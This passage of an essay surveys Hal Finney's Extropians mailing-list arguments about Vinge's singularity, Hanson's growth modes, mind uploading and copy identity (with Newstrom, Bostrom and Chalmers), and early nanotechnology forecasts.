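# Hal Finney's Extropians list writing on the singularity, uploading, nanotechnology and AI

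## Finney, the Extropians list and the debate over Vinge's singularity

Hal Finney (1956–2014) was an American programmer who, from 1991 into the 2000s, wrote regularly about the future on an email discussion list called Extropians. He is better known for his work on encryption and digital money. He earned an engineering degree at Caltech in 1979, worked on video games, and in 1991 volunteered to help Phil Zimmermann develop PGP, a free program for encrypting email. He later joined Zimmermann's company and stayed until he retired in 2011, according to *Hal Finney dies at 58; software developer and privacy activist* (Los Angeles Times, 2014). He devised a form of digital money in 2004 and took part in the first Bitcoin transaction. In *Hal Finney, Cryptographer and Bitcoin Pioneer, Dies at 58* (New York Times, 2014), Popper called him "a longtime futurist" and a regular on several futurist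 mailing lists.

On the Extropians list, Finney argued about the singularity, the upheaval that mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected once something smarter than a human existed. He also argued about the technologies that might cause it: uploading a person's mind to a computer, machines that build things atom by atom (nanotechnology), and self-improving artificial intelligence (AI).

### The list and its archives

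The Extropy Institute, run by the philosopher Max More, ran the list. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits on human lifespan and intelligence. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), More defined "extropy" as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and growth, and included free markets and "boundless expansion" among the things Extropians favoured. Finney recalled in *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996) that he had joined in August 1991. He also wrote for the institute's magazine, and the contents page in Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* (1993) lists his article on electronic cash.

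Other regulars included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about how to build an AI that would surpass its makers. The essay *a double feature on the extropians* also names the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as prominent members. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More recently debated AI online.

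Much of the early discussion is missing from public archives. The list was at first open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders. In August 1996, More told a subscriber that no archive covered the first five years and that the public one had started a couple of weeks before (*Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, 1996). He had almost all the old posts himself, but somebody would have to get the writers' permission to publish them (*Extropians list archives*, 1996). A few digests from 1993 have survived online. When Yudkowsky learned that five years of posts might be gone, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria (*Re: Nextropians*, 1999).

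The list restarted in 2003 as extropy-chat, and there is a gap of about a year and a half between the old public archive and the new one. A searchable edition of roughly 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors went online in March 2026, and its maker then added the extropy-chat messages, bringing the total to about 256,000. For practical purposes, Finney's record begins in mid-1996, when he was forty and had been on the list for five years, so it shows little of how he arrived at the views he held by then.

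### What "singularity" meant

Vinge began speaking about the singularity in the 1980s. In his main essay on it, written in 1993, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The word was older. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) point out in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)* that Vinge quoted a 1958 recollection by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. They note that one guess at von Neumann's meaning is a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity grows so fast that it reaches infinity at a definite date.

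In November 1996 Yudkowsky asked the list for help with a letter introducing newcomers to the singularity, titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, went through the outline point by point. He found the big picture plausible but doubted the outline's dates and its hopes for nanotechnology. He also observed that people on the list meant different things by "singularity." Some meant a literally infinite rate of progress, while others meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, a point in history after which things become so different that people from before it cannot comprehend them.

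An arithmetic example by Yudkowsky shows how someone could conclude that computer speed would become infinite in a finite time. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and suppose the researchers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years, so infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. Yudkowsky later said he meant this as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario.

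The singularity has no such date when it is defined as a horizon of comprehension, and Finney saw that this made it awkward to announce. By that definition, he wrote, "we are in the middle of a singularity." The human species is hundreds of thousands of years old, yet people from only a few thousand years ago would find most of what we do now incomprehensible. As progress quickens, the "comprehension horizon" shrinks. Under this definition, everyone alive today is already past the horizon of some earlier people, and nothing in particular has to happen in 2025.

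Vinge was worried about a difference in the minds themselves, which that point about the definition, though fair, misses. A child born four thousand years ago and raised today would presumably learn to drive and to program, because the child's brain would be much like ours and only the upbringing would differ. When "horizon" came up as a rival term in 1998, Vinge objected that it sounded like past technological changes, which humans were flexible enough to absorb. He expected something closer to the gap between a chimpanzee and a human.

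Yudkowsky took the same side, less patiently, in March 2002. In *Re: Some questions on the Extropy Institute philosophy*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined the singularity as the point at which technology improves on human intelligence, and the breakdown of our models that follows. He said this was Vinge's definition and called the version about general acceleration a "noncanonical mutant spinoff meme." He was right about Vinge but wrong to treat the acceleration version as a latecomer, since von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, was about accelerating progress and did not mention superhuman minds.

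Vinge's definition of the singularity also did not require machines. Finney had first come across the idea in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, and in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) he reminded the list that advanced AI does not seem to cause the singularity in the novel. Instead, technology gives people something like telepathy, and they begin to merge into a group mind. He had noted in 1996 that a group mind fitted poorly with the individualism of most Extropians.

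In his 1996 reply, Finney also used an example to distinguish progress per calendar year from progress per year of experience, which people conflate when they talk about runaway progress. If everyone thought and lived ten times as fast, ten calendar years would contain a hundred years of experience. If computers doubled in power every two years of their designers' experience, someone who had not sped up would count fifty doublings in a decade instead of five. The designers would notice nothing unusual, because each doubling would still take them two years of experience. In Finney's words, "We have just re-scaled the passage of time." Vinge agreed in 1998 that minds sped up in this way would look superhuman from outside without becoming much greater within themselves.

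The example works only if everything speeds up together. Suppose an advance takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, and only the thinking becomes ten times faster. The advance now takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 years. Outsiders see progress speed up by a factor of about 1.8, not ten. The fast thinkers experience the 0.55 years as five and a half, when the same advance used to take them one, so progress seems slower to them than before.

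### Hanson's debate of September 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organised a formal exchange, which he introduced in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). He invited 34 people, including Finney, to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each one. From 6 to 20 September, anybody could join an open discussion on the Extropians list. Finney posted his two main contributions there on 7 September, but did not write one of the thirteen commentaries.

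Most of the thirteen accepted that human-level AI was possible but disputed what Vinge said would follow. Max More questioned two assumptions. The first was that superintelligence, a mind much more capable than any human, would come quickly and almost automatically after human-level AI. More saw no reason for this, since cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make themselves smarter. The second was that a superintelligence would change everything within days or weeks. More replied that it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity."

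Sandberg asked instead whether the leaders in technology would pull away from everyone else. He reasoned that they would if technology accumulated faster than it spread, perhaps until one small group dominated the rest. But technology also spreads through trade, publication and imitation, and Sandberg thought it was spreading faster than it used to. In Sweden, the mobile phone had gone from a rich man's toy to an ordinary possession in about a decade. Even its nuclear weapons had not enabled the United States to stop other countries from building their own. He concluded that no single invention was likely to give its first owner control of the world. Sandberg had also sorted the meanings of "singularity" himself, and he warned against the one in which humanity passes into something unknowable, because people used it to close off further inquiry.

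Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined three claims: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. A person could accept the first two and reject the third, as Bostrom was inclined to do.

Under this pressure Vinge reduced his position to two statements. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and once it existed, progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He still thought a very fast transition was most likely, but he considered that a bet rather than part of the concept. Hanson conceded defeat, though not on the substance. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold a discussion together, but found that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhumans.

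### Finney's insects

The claim that posthumans (beings descended from us, or made by us, with abilities far beyond ours) would be unknowable drew more criticism than anything else in the debate. Finney contributed a post he had first sent in July. It challenges a popular argument: posthumans will stand as far above us as we stand above insects, and since insects understand nothing about people, we can understand nothing about posthumans.

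Finney objected that insects probably do not understand anything and may not even be conscious. Their failure to understand humans is therefore no evidence about what happens when a creature that does understand things meets a greater one. To make the comparison fair, Finney proposed replacing "understanding" with something insects do have, a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, using a model of its surroundings that evolution built into it, even if it is unaware of having one.

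Finney thought that this picture works about as well for humans as for everything else, at the insect's level of detail. Butterflies avoid large animals as a threat, and this prediction holds for humans because some of them try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches do even better and thrive around people. By analogy, we should expect to draw some simple conclusions about posthumans, at the level we can grasp, while missing nearly all of their mental life. Finney suggested that Hanson's arguments from selection and evolution might be of this kind.

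This is a good reply to the claim of total unknowability. It uses the opponents' own comparison against them, and it probably understates the human position, because humans, unlike insects, can reason about minds in general. Hanson made a similar point in his commentary, arguing that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, whereas humans are capable of it. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition.

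The analogy is much weaker as reassurance. A butterfly's rule about large animals doesn't help it against ploughing or spraying, which kill far more butterflies than nets do. Finney asked whether the insect's model succeeds in its own terms, but a model that leaves out insecticide can do that until the insect is sprayed. His examples are also species that have survived living with people. Lice and roaches have had a very long time to adapt to us, through the deaths of those that adapted badly, while humans would meet posthumans without any such history. Finney therefore gives good reason to think that some predictions about posthumans will come true, but much less reason to think that they will be the ones that matter most to us.

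### How fast is fast?

Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. Many people would grant that our descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge predicted this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain, and that processors had become vastly faster in the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

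In *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Finney answered that Vinge probably had no such simple relationship in mind. Computers would matter because they could run larger and more accurate simulations than a brain can, and below some threshold they would hardly matter at all. That would explain Hanson's second fact, since the world still had too little computing power to make a difference. Finney then proposed comparing total computer power with total human brainpower. Computer power grows with Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power for a given price) multiplied by the growth of the economy that buys the machines. In a few decades, he argued, computers would dominate the total. If they had problem-solving methods as good as ours, and came to have thousands, then millions, then billions of times humanity's brainpower, he thought it plausible that the ability to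 solve problems would grow by a similar factor.

In *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson did not dispute the projection, but he was not sure it was fast enough to amount to Vinge's scenario. Even if total computer power was the right measure and kept growing at the same pace after coming to dominate the economy, it would double perhaps every two years.

The arithmetic supports him. If computing power doubles every two years, then from the day computers equal all human brains together, a thousandfold lead takes twenty years, a millionfold lead forty and a billionfold lead sixty. Adding Finney's economic growth, with the stock of machines doubling every fifteen years, shortens the sixty to about fifty-three. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two after the singularity, or a day or two. At one doubling every two years, computing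 power grows by about 6% in two months. An economy that kept up this pace would grow by 41% a year, compared with less than 5% for a fifteen-year doubling time. That would still be extraordinary, but people would see it coming.

The weak point of the calculation is that both men had fixed the doubling time in advance. It is odd to assume that machines with a thousand times humanity's ability would still need two years per doubling when designing better machines. If the gains feed back in full, the result is Yudkowsky's four-year series. Hanson resisted this because he thought design problems get harder as designers get better. His evidence was that engineers had used ever better computer tools for decades and Moore's law had not sped up. Nobody in the debate had a measurement that could settle which effect would be larger.

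A second gap lies between computing power and ability. Finney addressed it by making his claim conditional on computers having methods as good as ours. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen commentators, illustrated why that condition matters. He wrote that if we can now model the mind of a small insect, and in forty years have machines a million times more powerful, then without better designs we get "a lot of very fast insects."

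Finney also suspected that economic growth might be the wrong measure. New ideas could leave the laboratories much faster than society could adopt them, and the result might be "social shear", with some people racing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold everything together. The metaphor comes from mechanics, where a material tears if its layers slide past each other too fast, and Finney added that such strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson answered that growth had long worked this way, with always more ideas than anybody could carry out. They agreed on the mechanism, but the gaps between invention and use in the history Hanson appealed to were modest, so that history gives little reason to think society could cope with a gap a thousand times wider.

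### Growth modes

Hanson's figures then moved Finney closer to seeing the singularity as a datable event. In a study of world output since prehistory, Hanson found that growth had come in a series of exponential "modes", each with a fixed doubling time far shorter than the last. Finney summarised the result in October 1999, in a passage that survives in Hanson's *Re: Is lifespan following Moore's Law* (1999). He wrote that the next mode might double output every year or two, the one after it every few weeks, "and pretty soon we are at a singularity again." Finney, who in 1996 had treated the horizon as something that moves along with us, now thought the singularity might be "a specific point in time", when things change fundamentally and irreversibly.

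The reasoning is sound if new modes keep arriving forever. Suppose each mode lasts for seven doublings and each doubling time is a hundredth of the one before. A mode with a doubling time of 6.3 years then lasts 44 years, the next about five months, and the one after that less than two days. The whole infinite series fits into less than 45 years. Hanson replied that after seeing roughly four modes, it was presumptuous to project dozens more. He thought one or perhaps two more was a safe guess, and dramatic enough. He also thought such curve-fitting was much more informative than speculation about nanotechnology and AI, whereas Finney had used it to make that speculation more credible.

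Finney questioned the study in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000). He was alarmed to find that one of its data series multiplied output by four to allow for better products since 1800, and he wondered whether estimates of world output over millennia meant much. He also doubted that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years, when fifteen seemed more realistic. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, replied that the world was still midway between farming and industry, where growth runs at half its eventual rate. That gives a doubling time of 12.6 years, which is close enough to fifteen to be consistent with the model but does not confirm it.

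That October Finney looked at a rival paper, which fitted population and financial data to a curve that becomes infinite between 2050 and 2060. He complained in *Financial singularity* (2000) that a good fit was not hard to get with so many adjustable parameters. The paper's ending annoyed him more, and he called it "a letdown." After pages of equations pointing to infinite output, the paper ended by discussing ecological collapse and living in balance with nature, as if its authors did not believe their own model.

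He treated Hanson's model with more respect. In *Re: technological accleration?* (September 2001), he gave the doubling times as 224,000 years for hunting, 904 for farming and 6.3 for industry, and reasoned that another hundredfold speedup would bring the doubling time down to a few weeks. At one doubling every three weeks, output grows more than 100,000-fold in a year. Finney said that he could not imagine such a world. He called the extrapolation risky, but thought that it would break the historical pattern if no further transition ever came. Three or four growth modes are too few to establish a pattern with much confidence.

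Finney returned to the subject in October 2004, when Hanson published a popular essay on the growth modes. In *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Finney compared the essay with an older paper in which Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, so no single invention was likely to set off very rapid growth. The two are compatible, strictly speaking, because in the older paper Hanson asked what could cause such a jump and found no single technology that would be enough, while in the growth-modes work he extrapolated from earlier jumps without having to name a cause. But anyone who expects the next mode because of that extrapolation still has to explain what would drive it and why the economy would absorb it so much faster than it absorbed the computer.

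## Uploading, copies and personal identity

Hanson had already described a technology that might drive such a jump. In *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 article in the Extropy Institute's magazine *Extropy*, he supposed that people learn to copy brains before they can write a human-level AI. A scan would record each small unit of a brain, such as a cell or a synapse, with its state and connections, and a computer would run the resulting model. The model is an upload, a person's mind running as a program. Hanson compared making one to moving software onto a new kind of machine, which programmers can do without understanding how the software works. Nobody would have to raise or train a copy of an upload, so the upload population could grow as fast as factories built hardware.

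Whether a person should want to be uploaded depends on whether the upload would be that same person. If it would be someone else with the same memories, a scan that destroys the brain kills the original person. Finney, who had commented on drafts of Hanson's article, thought the upload would be the same person. He argued the point on the Extropians list for years, most persistently with Harvey Newstrom, an engineer and consultant.

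### The pattern view

In *Re: The Copy Paradox* (November 1997), Finney suggested that identity consists of patterns of processing: "Reproduce the pattern, and you reproduce the identity." On this view, a person survives wherever the same pattern of mental processing continues. A copy's brain has to run the same program, so looking like the original is not enough.

Newstrom had a twin brother and thought this might explain his scepticism. He wrote that he would not agree to be shot even if someone set his brother's brain to exactly the same state as his own. He wanted to go on experiencing life, and nothing done to his brother affected that. A week earlier, he had made the same point about transporters. He might walk into one, be scanned, and walk out unchanged without ever learning whether a duplicate had appeared elsewhere. He could not see how the duplicate's existence would make it acceptable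 to kill him.

Newstrom also asked whether Finney would become a slave if his copy stayed free, or take a pay cut if his copy kept the full salary. Finney said no, because a slave and a free man do not have the same thoughts, so the copy would no longer be a copy. He would accept only a case with no divergence, in which he falls asleep, someone copies him and destroys the original, and the copy wakes up. This answers Newstrom's examples but makes the pattern view much less comforting, because Finney said that even a copy made a few minutes ago was not good enough.

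Finney gave two arguments for the view. In one, he supposed that you are already an upload. You would presumably not mind if the computer suspended your program for a while, or if you ran on a network in which parts of your program moved between processors. He concluded that you should not mind stopping on one computer and resuming on another, which amounts to starting a copy and destroying the original. But a suspended program keeps its hardware, and a program spread over a network keeps running. Stopping and restarting elsewhere preserves neither the hardware nor the continuous running, so Finney also needs to assume that neither matters, which Newstrom disputed.

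The other argument describes a traveller who keeps spare bodies on many planets and moves between them by transmitting his brain state. After several trips he remembers them all and sees no reason to regard them as deaths. This is a good prediction of how such travellers would feel but poor evidence that they survive, because the person who wakes up would have the same memories and confidence even if every trip had killed the person who set out.

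### Pausing and moving

Finney had taken the upload's point of view a year earlier, in November 1996, when another subscriber predicted that most people would upload gradually. He asked readers to imagine being a program on one machine when a roomier machine becomes available, and whether they would shut down and restart on the new one or insist on moving one line of code at a time. Thinking of himself as a program inclined him to believe that his identity would survive the interruption, and he concluded that the same held for copies "which span meat and machine."

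In July 1998, Finney turned this into a series of cases and asked Newstrom which step would kill him. The series began with pausing and resuming a program, as shared computers do all the time. It ended with permanently switching off one of two computers running the same program in perfect sync.

Newstrom objected at the start that pausing him would be "killing me and then unkilling me," much like cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. He minded stopping while the rest of the universe carried on, though not the gaps between a processor's clock ticks. Finney asked whether an upload on a slow computer would then count as dead below some speed, and whether delays of a millisecond would frighten Newstrom. Newstrom did not know whether resuming on another machine would kill him. He thought that moving a program really meant loading a copy and killing the original.

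Finney has the stronger argument in this exchange. Newstrom accepted that he would be alive again after a pause, so what he called death is temporary and not what he feared. Newstrom's doubt about moving is harder to answer, because it concerns whether the program that resumes is his.

### The circuit argument

Finney then tried to show that there may be no definite answer to how many programs are running. He developed the argument over several days and gave the fullest version on 16 July. Its steps, with Newstrom's answers, are as follows.

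1. A computer has wires and transistors twice as thick as necessary, and it runs one conscious program. Shaving away half the thickness harms nobody. Newstrom at first complained that Finney kept asking the same question, and Finney later took him to have agreed. But Newstrom's words were that cutting the circuits in half "increases the number of circuits but destroys nothing." He seems to have pictured someone slicing the computer lengthwise and keeping both halves, while Finney meant throwing one half away.
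2. A divider now runs down the middle of every component, and somebody can switch it between conducting and insulating. The two sides are electrically identical, so they stay synchronized either way. Newstrom doubted this. Two machines cannot use the same network number, write to one disk at the same moment or both print the same page, so they would have to adapt and would drift apart.
3. No electron crosses the divider even when it conducts, so switching it alters no electron's path. Newstrom replied that something must then have divided the machine already, and that somebody must have loaded the software twice.
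4. A switch that alters no electron's path cannot turn one person into two. Newstrom thought it could, just as one cell becomes two by dividing.
5. The insulation can vary smoothly, so anyone who sees two people at the end must accept that one person gradually became two. Newstrom accepted this. If the halves noticed nothing, he told Finney, that was only because Finney had restricted what they could perceive.
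6. Two synchronized computers therefore run one person, and switching one off kills nobody. Newstrom had already said of a computer with duplicate parts that it ran two copies of him, and that each would ask for the other to be killed.

Newstrom's point about disks and printers is true of ordinary computers, but Finney could avoid it by giving both halves the same simulated surroundings. Their real disagreement is over the fourth step. Finney held that two perfectly synchronized instances of a person are no different from one. Newstrom counted machines instead, but never explained what makes two joined circuits two rather than one.

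### Bostrom's version

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, supplied the missing explanation. He too imagined a conscious program on a computer made of copper wires, with an identical simulated world for each copy. He pictured a plane along each wire that no current crosses, replaced it with an insulating sheet, and finally pulled the halves apart. In his view, one stream of experience becomes two when the sheet is inserted. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards it could not, and each half could process different inputs independently. The electrons still take the same paths, but Bostrom thought the change in what would happen in other circumstances was enough to create a second stream.

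Bostrom also accepted the gradual case that Finney had presented as absurd. He held that if an imperfect insulator lets signals through with some probability, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. His main reason for counting copies separately was moral. If two identical brains share a single experience, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, which he found very hard to believe.

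Bostrom's account also has an odd consequence. Shaving half the metal off a thick wire removes nothing that matters, but removing the same metal after someone has inserted an insulating sheet ends a stream of experience. In both cases the electrons in the remaining half carry on exactly as before. Finney could reasonably say that this is as hard to believe as Bostrom's example about pain. Bostrom specified that he was counting experiences, not people, since one person might have two identical experiences at once. Someone could therefore agree with him and still hold, with Finney, that switching off one computer kills nobody, although it would end an experience.

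Bostrom did not credit Finney or the list with the splitting circuit. He thanked Finney and eight other people for comments in a closing note, but his references include no mailing-list posts. He could find only one explicit opinion in the literature on whether duplicate brains share one experience, that of the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who thought they do. Finney had defended the same position with a very similar circuit eight years before Bostrom's paper, though this doesn't show that Bostrom took the idea from him.

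### Chalmers on gradual and sudden uploading

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) later set out the dispute between Finney and Newstrom in a more general form in *Mind Uploading*. He distinguished replacing parts of a brain over time from scanning it and loading the result into a computer. He gave an argument for pessimism that resembles Newstrom's transporter. If a scan leaves the original unharmed, the upload is evidently somebody else. Destroying the original doesn't change the upload, so the upload should be somebody else in that case too.

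His argument for optimism starts from gradual replacement. If a surgeon replaces one per cent of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job, the patient seems to survive every operation. Completing the replacement in days, or even minutes, should make no difference, and at its fastest the process is hard to distinguish from destroying the brain and starting an upload.

The argument for optimism is a challenge to Newstrom, who changed his mind about gradual replacement. In 1997 he rejected even the slow exchange of neurons, but in *The Copy Question* (Newstrom, 1999) he called replacing them one at a time the only acceptable form of uploading he had heard of. But he also saw a problem with it, because a brain built from the discarded neurons would also feel that it was him and want to live.

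The argument for pessimism is a stronger objection to Finney's view. If two copies wake up in different rooms, each continues the original pattern, but they are not the same person as each other, so they cannot both be identical to the original. Finney's requirement of perfect synchrony only postpones the problem until they wake. Chalmers discusses a reply, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, that survival does not require strict identity and that having two successors may be about as good as having one. This is probably the best reply open to Finney, but he would have to give up the claim that reproducing the pattern reproduces the identity. Chalmers thought gradual uploading was the safest kind and was less sure about sudden uploading.

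### Living with copies

By August 1998 Finney was willing to go further than his argument supported. He wrote that in a world where temporary copies were easy to make, he could probably get comfortable with pushing a "self-terminate button" if a very recent copy of him continued. Permanent copies, he thought, would cause problems over resources. He expected to get used to the loss, as people get used to losing their last drowsy thoughts before sleep. He suggested practising by having every copy push the button, with a random choice deciding which one continued.

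But a temporary copy that has spent the day working is no longer synchronized with the others, so the circuit argument doesn't apply to ending it. Nine months earlier, Finney had also ruled out relying on a copy that was minutes old. The case for ending the temporary copy then rests on the judgement that losing a day's memories is tolerable. Many people might share that judgement, but Newstrom could fairly call it a preference rather than a discovery about identity.

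Finney (1998) also liked the idea of keeping the copies, and imagined an "extended family" of duplicates who had diverged to various degrees, supported each other and met for reunions. Billy Brown, another subscriber, objected that anyone able to upload a mind could redesign it and do much better. Finney replied that uploading was like copying a Rembrandt, while redesigning a mind was like being Rembrandt. An upload needs a good enough scan and enough computing power, whereas a redesign needs an understanding of how the brain produces thought. He expected a long gap between the two.

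### How many copies count?

Finney repeated the circuit argument on the Everything list, a forum for theories in which all possible universes exist. Members were discussing whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics makes people immortal, since it holds that every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so there is always a branch in which they survive. Jacques Mallah said it does not, because dying in some branches reduces your total "measure", the weight a theory gives to each observer or outcome. He compared this to killing 50 of 100 copies of you, which he took to mean that you are "50% likely to be killed."

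Finney answered in November 1998 that if the 100 copies are identical, you are still alive, and that there was only ever one consciousness, running in parallel in 100 brains. He imagined a conscious AI on 100 synchronized computers, with wires joining every point in each machine to the matching points in the others. The wires' resistance could vary smoothly, and he found it unreasonable that the AI's consciousness should split at some exact resistance.

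Finney knew that counting copies separately leads to strange results. In September 1997, he imagined a person betting on a thousand-to-one longshot overnight and arranging for a million copies of themselves to be made if they won. If every copy counts, the winners outweigh the losers by about a thousand to one (a million copies times a one-in-a-thousand chance), so the bettor should expect to wake up having won, even though the copying does not affect the race.

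By 2005, however, Finney thought the number of copies mattered. "Copying a mind will double its measure," he wrote that April, whereas the splitting of worlds leaves it unchanged. He could still say that one consciousness runs in all 100 brains and only has more measure than it would in 50. But two months later he argued that people used to copying would work as hard to make a copy as we do to avoid dying. If doubling your measure is worth that much, halving it is a serious loss, so Finney had in effect conceded most of what Mallah had said.

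### Copying as reproduction

The later argument begins in May 2000, when Newstrom said that the question about copies was about words and had no right answer. Finney agreed, although in 1998 he had insisted that they were not arguing about semantics. He proposed asking instead which attitudes would become common. He argued that minds that think it right to copy themselves, or right to die if enough copies survive, will leave more copies and outnumber the rest. Ten days earlier, Finney had predicted that such values would dominate morality "whether we like it or not." Finney (2002) expected the same success for people who anticipate the experiences of all their duplicates.

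The fullest version of Finney's argument about copying is in a post to the Everything list from about 11 June 2005, the date of a reply that quotes it. He argued that copying is like biological reproduction, so people in a society long used to it will want copies of themselves, as genes "want" to spread. He thought evolution would favour making a copy, even with one of the two certain to be tortured, over remaining uncopied with a small chance of torture.

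Stathis Papaioannou replied that richer people have fewer children and that hardly any man wants thousands. He added that what evolution favours does not tell us what we ought to do. The second objection matters because Finney had claimed to predict how people "would and should behave."

Hanson's 1994 article answers the point about birth rates better than Finney did. Hanson thought low fertility was temporary, because the world was changing faster than humans could evolve. Uploads could reproduce fast enough for selection to catch up, and lenders would speed up the process by financing the copies most likely to repay them. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied as long as the copies' wages make their lives worth living. A few like her could drive contract lawyers' wages down to the lowest that any of them would accept, and most contract lawyers would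 then be copies of one person.

Hanson also included a cost that Finney left out, the hardware each copy has to pay for. Uploads who copied themselves wildly would so become a smaller share of the population, as would those too shy to copy themselves. Selection would favour whatever earned a lineage the best long-term return. Finney's claim that copying "swamps consideration of quality of life" therefore holds only while copies are cheap and can support themselves.

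Finney was uneasy about where this led, and in July 2000 he asked Hanson why he would want countless copies of himself living on subsistence wages, perhaps in bonded servitude. Hanson replied that he would enjoy knowing there were many of him, and that the main question was whether a life was worth living, even if it was very poor. Finney's prediction is a reason to expect people with Hanson's preference to become numerous, but not a reason to share it.

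### Experiments on conscious programs

Early attempts at uploading would probably go wrong. In his 1996 reply to Yudkowsky, Finney warned that research on uploading and AI might expose conscious observers to "possibly painful or horrifying experiences," and that this might slow the research. He admitted that AI was then so primitive that the worry seemed almost laughable. It has since become an ordinary subject of academic work. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), for example, Bostrom and Shulman wrote that advances in AI made it timely to consider a society that includes digital minds, some of them perhaps sentient.

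Hanson had expected models that got some detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. He also predicted that somebody would try to change uploads' values with drug-like modifications or even torture, rerunning each experiment from the same starting point. If Finney was right in 1998, running one such experiment on a hundred synchronized machines would be no worse than running it on one, whereas Bostrom's view implies that it would be a hundred times worse.

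A post from July 2000, probably by Finney although the author's name is missing from the archive, replied to a subscriber who had volunteered his frozen body for the first uploading experiments. The writer asked whether he would still volunteer if the procedure were 99% likely to just destroy his brain, or if a successful upload might wake to sensory deprivation, madness and pain. The writer thought it would be better to recruit people on their deathbeds, explain the risks fully and pay their families millions of dollars. On the pattern view, the person who wakes up in the computer is the one who consented, but on Newstrom's view it is a new person who did not.

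## Nanotechnology and the habit of predicting breakthroughs in twenty years

Many Extropians expected nanotechnology to supply the fine tools that brain scanning would need. They used the term for Eric Drexler's programme, which centred on the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that would build objects, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Finney wanted the programme to succeed but doubted that it would soon. He also distrusted forecasts of any kind that put a breakthrough about twenty years away.

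### The first assembler

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas react when they happen to collide. An assembler would hold a reactive fragment on the tip of an arm and press it against a chosen spot. The arm's position would determine which bond forms, and its force would supply any energy the reaction needed. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this mechanosynthesis. They point out that Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist."

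An assembler's ability to copy itself matters because atoms are so small. A single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 1.6 million years to build one gram of diamond. If it and its copies first kept copying themselves, 46 doublings would produce about 70 trillion assemblers, which together could build the gram in under a second.

In his 1996 reply to Yudkowsky, Finney called building the first assembler a "fundamental chicken and egg problem." An assembler would contain millions of atoms, and the tools for moving atoms one at a time were slow. IBM researchers had spelled out the company's name with 35 atoms in 1989, and Finney had seen little progress since. He wrote that "things will be fine" once an assembler existed, but that the path to it was very uncertain.

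The IBM researchers had used a scanning probe microscope, whose fine tip can detect and push single atoms. In September 1997 Finney thought most researchers favoured this instrument as the way to nanotechnology, and he regretted it. He expected them to learn to arrange five atoms, then ten, then a hundred, with nothing really useful to sell until they could arrange millions. He preferred to start from biotechnology, by modifying the molecular machinery of living cells, because each stage could yield products to sell, such as sensors, artificial tissues and chips with biological parts, and so pay for the next. Cells and chemical reactions also make products by the billion from the start, whereas a probe makes them one at a time. He still thought probes could provide data on groups of atoms too large to simulate exactly.

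### Betting on the Feynman Grand Prize

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, offers the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize for a working nanoscale robot arm and a working nanoscale computing device. Freitas and Merkle date the prize to November 1995 and describe its rules. The arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres (nm) on a side, position its tip to within 0.1 nm, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and make at least a thousand accurate movements a second for a full minute. The computing device must fit inside a 50 nm cube, add any two 8-bit binary numbers, and show the answer as a pattern of raised bumps on a surface. Neither device has to copy itself, but the winner must give the judges 32 copies of each to test, if necessary to destruction.

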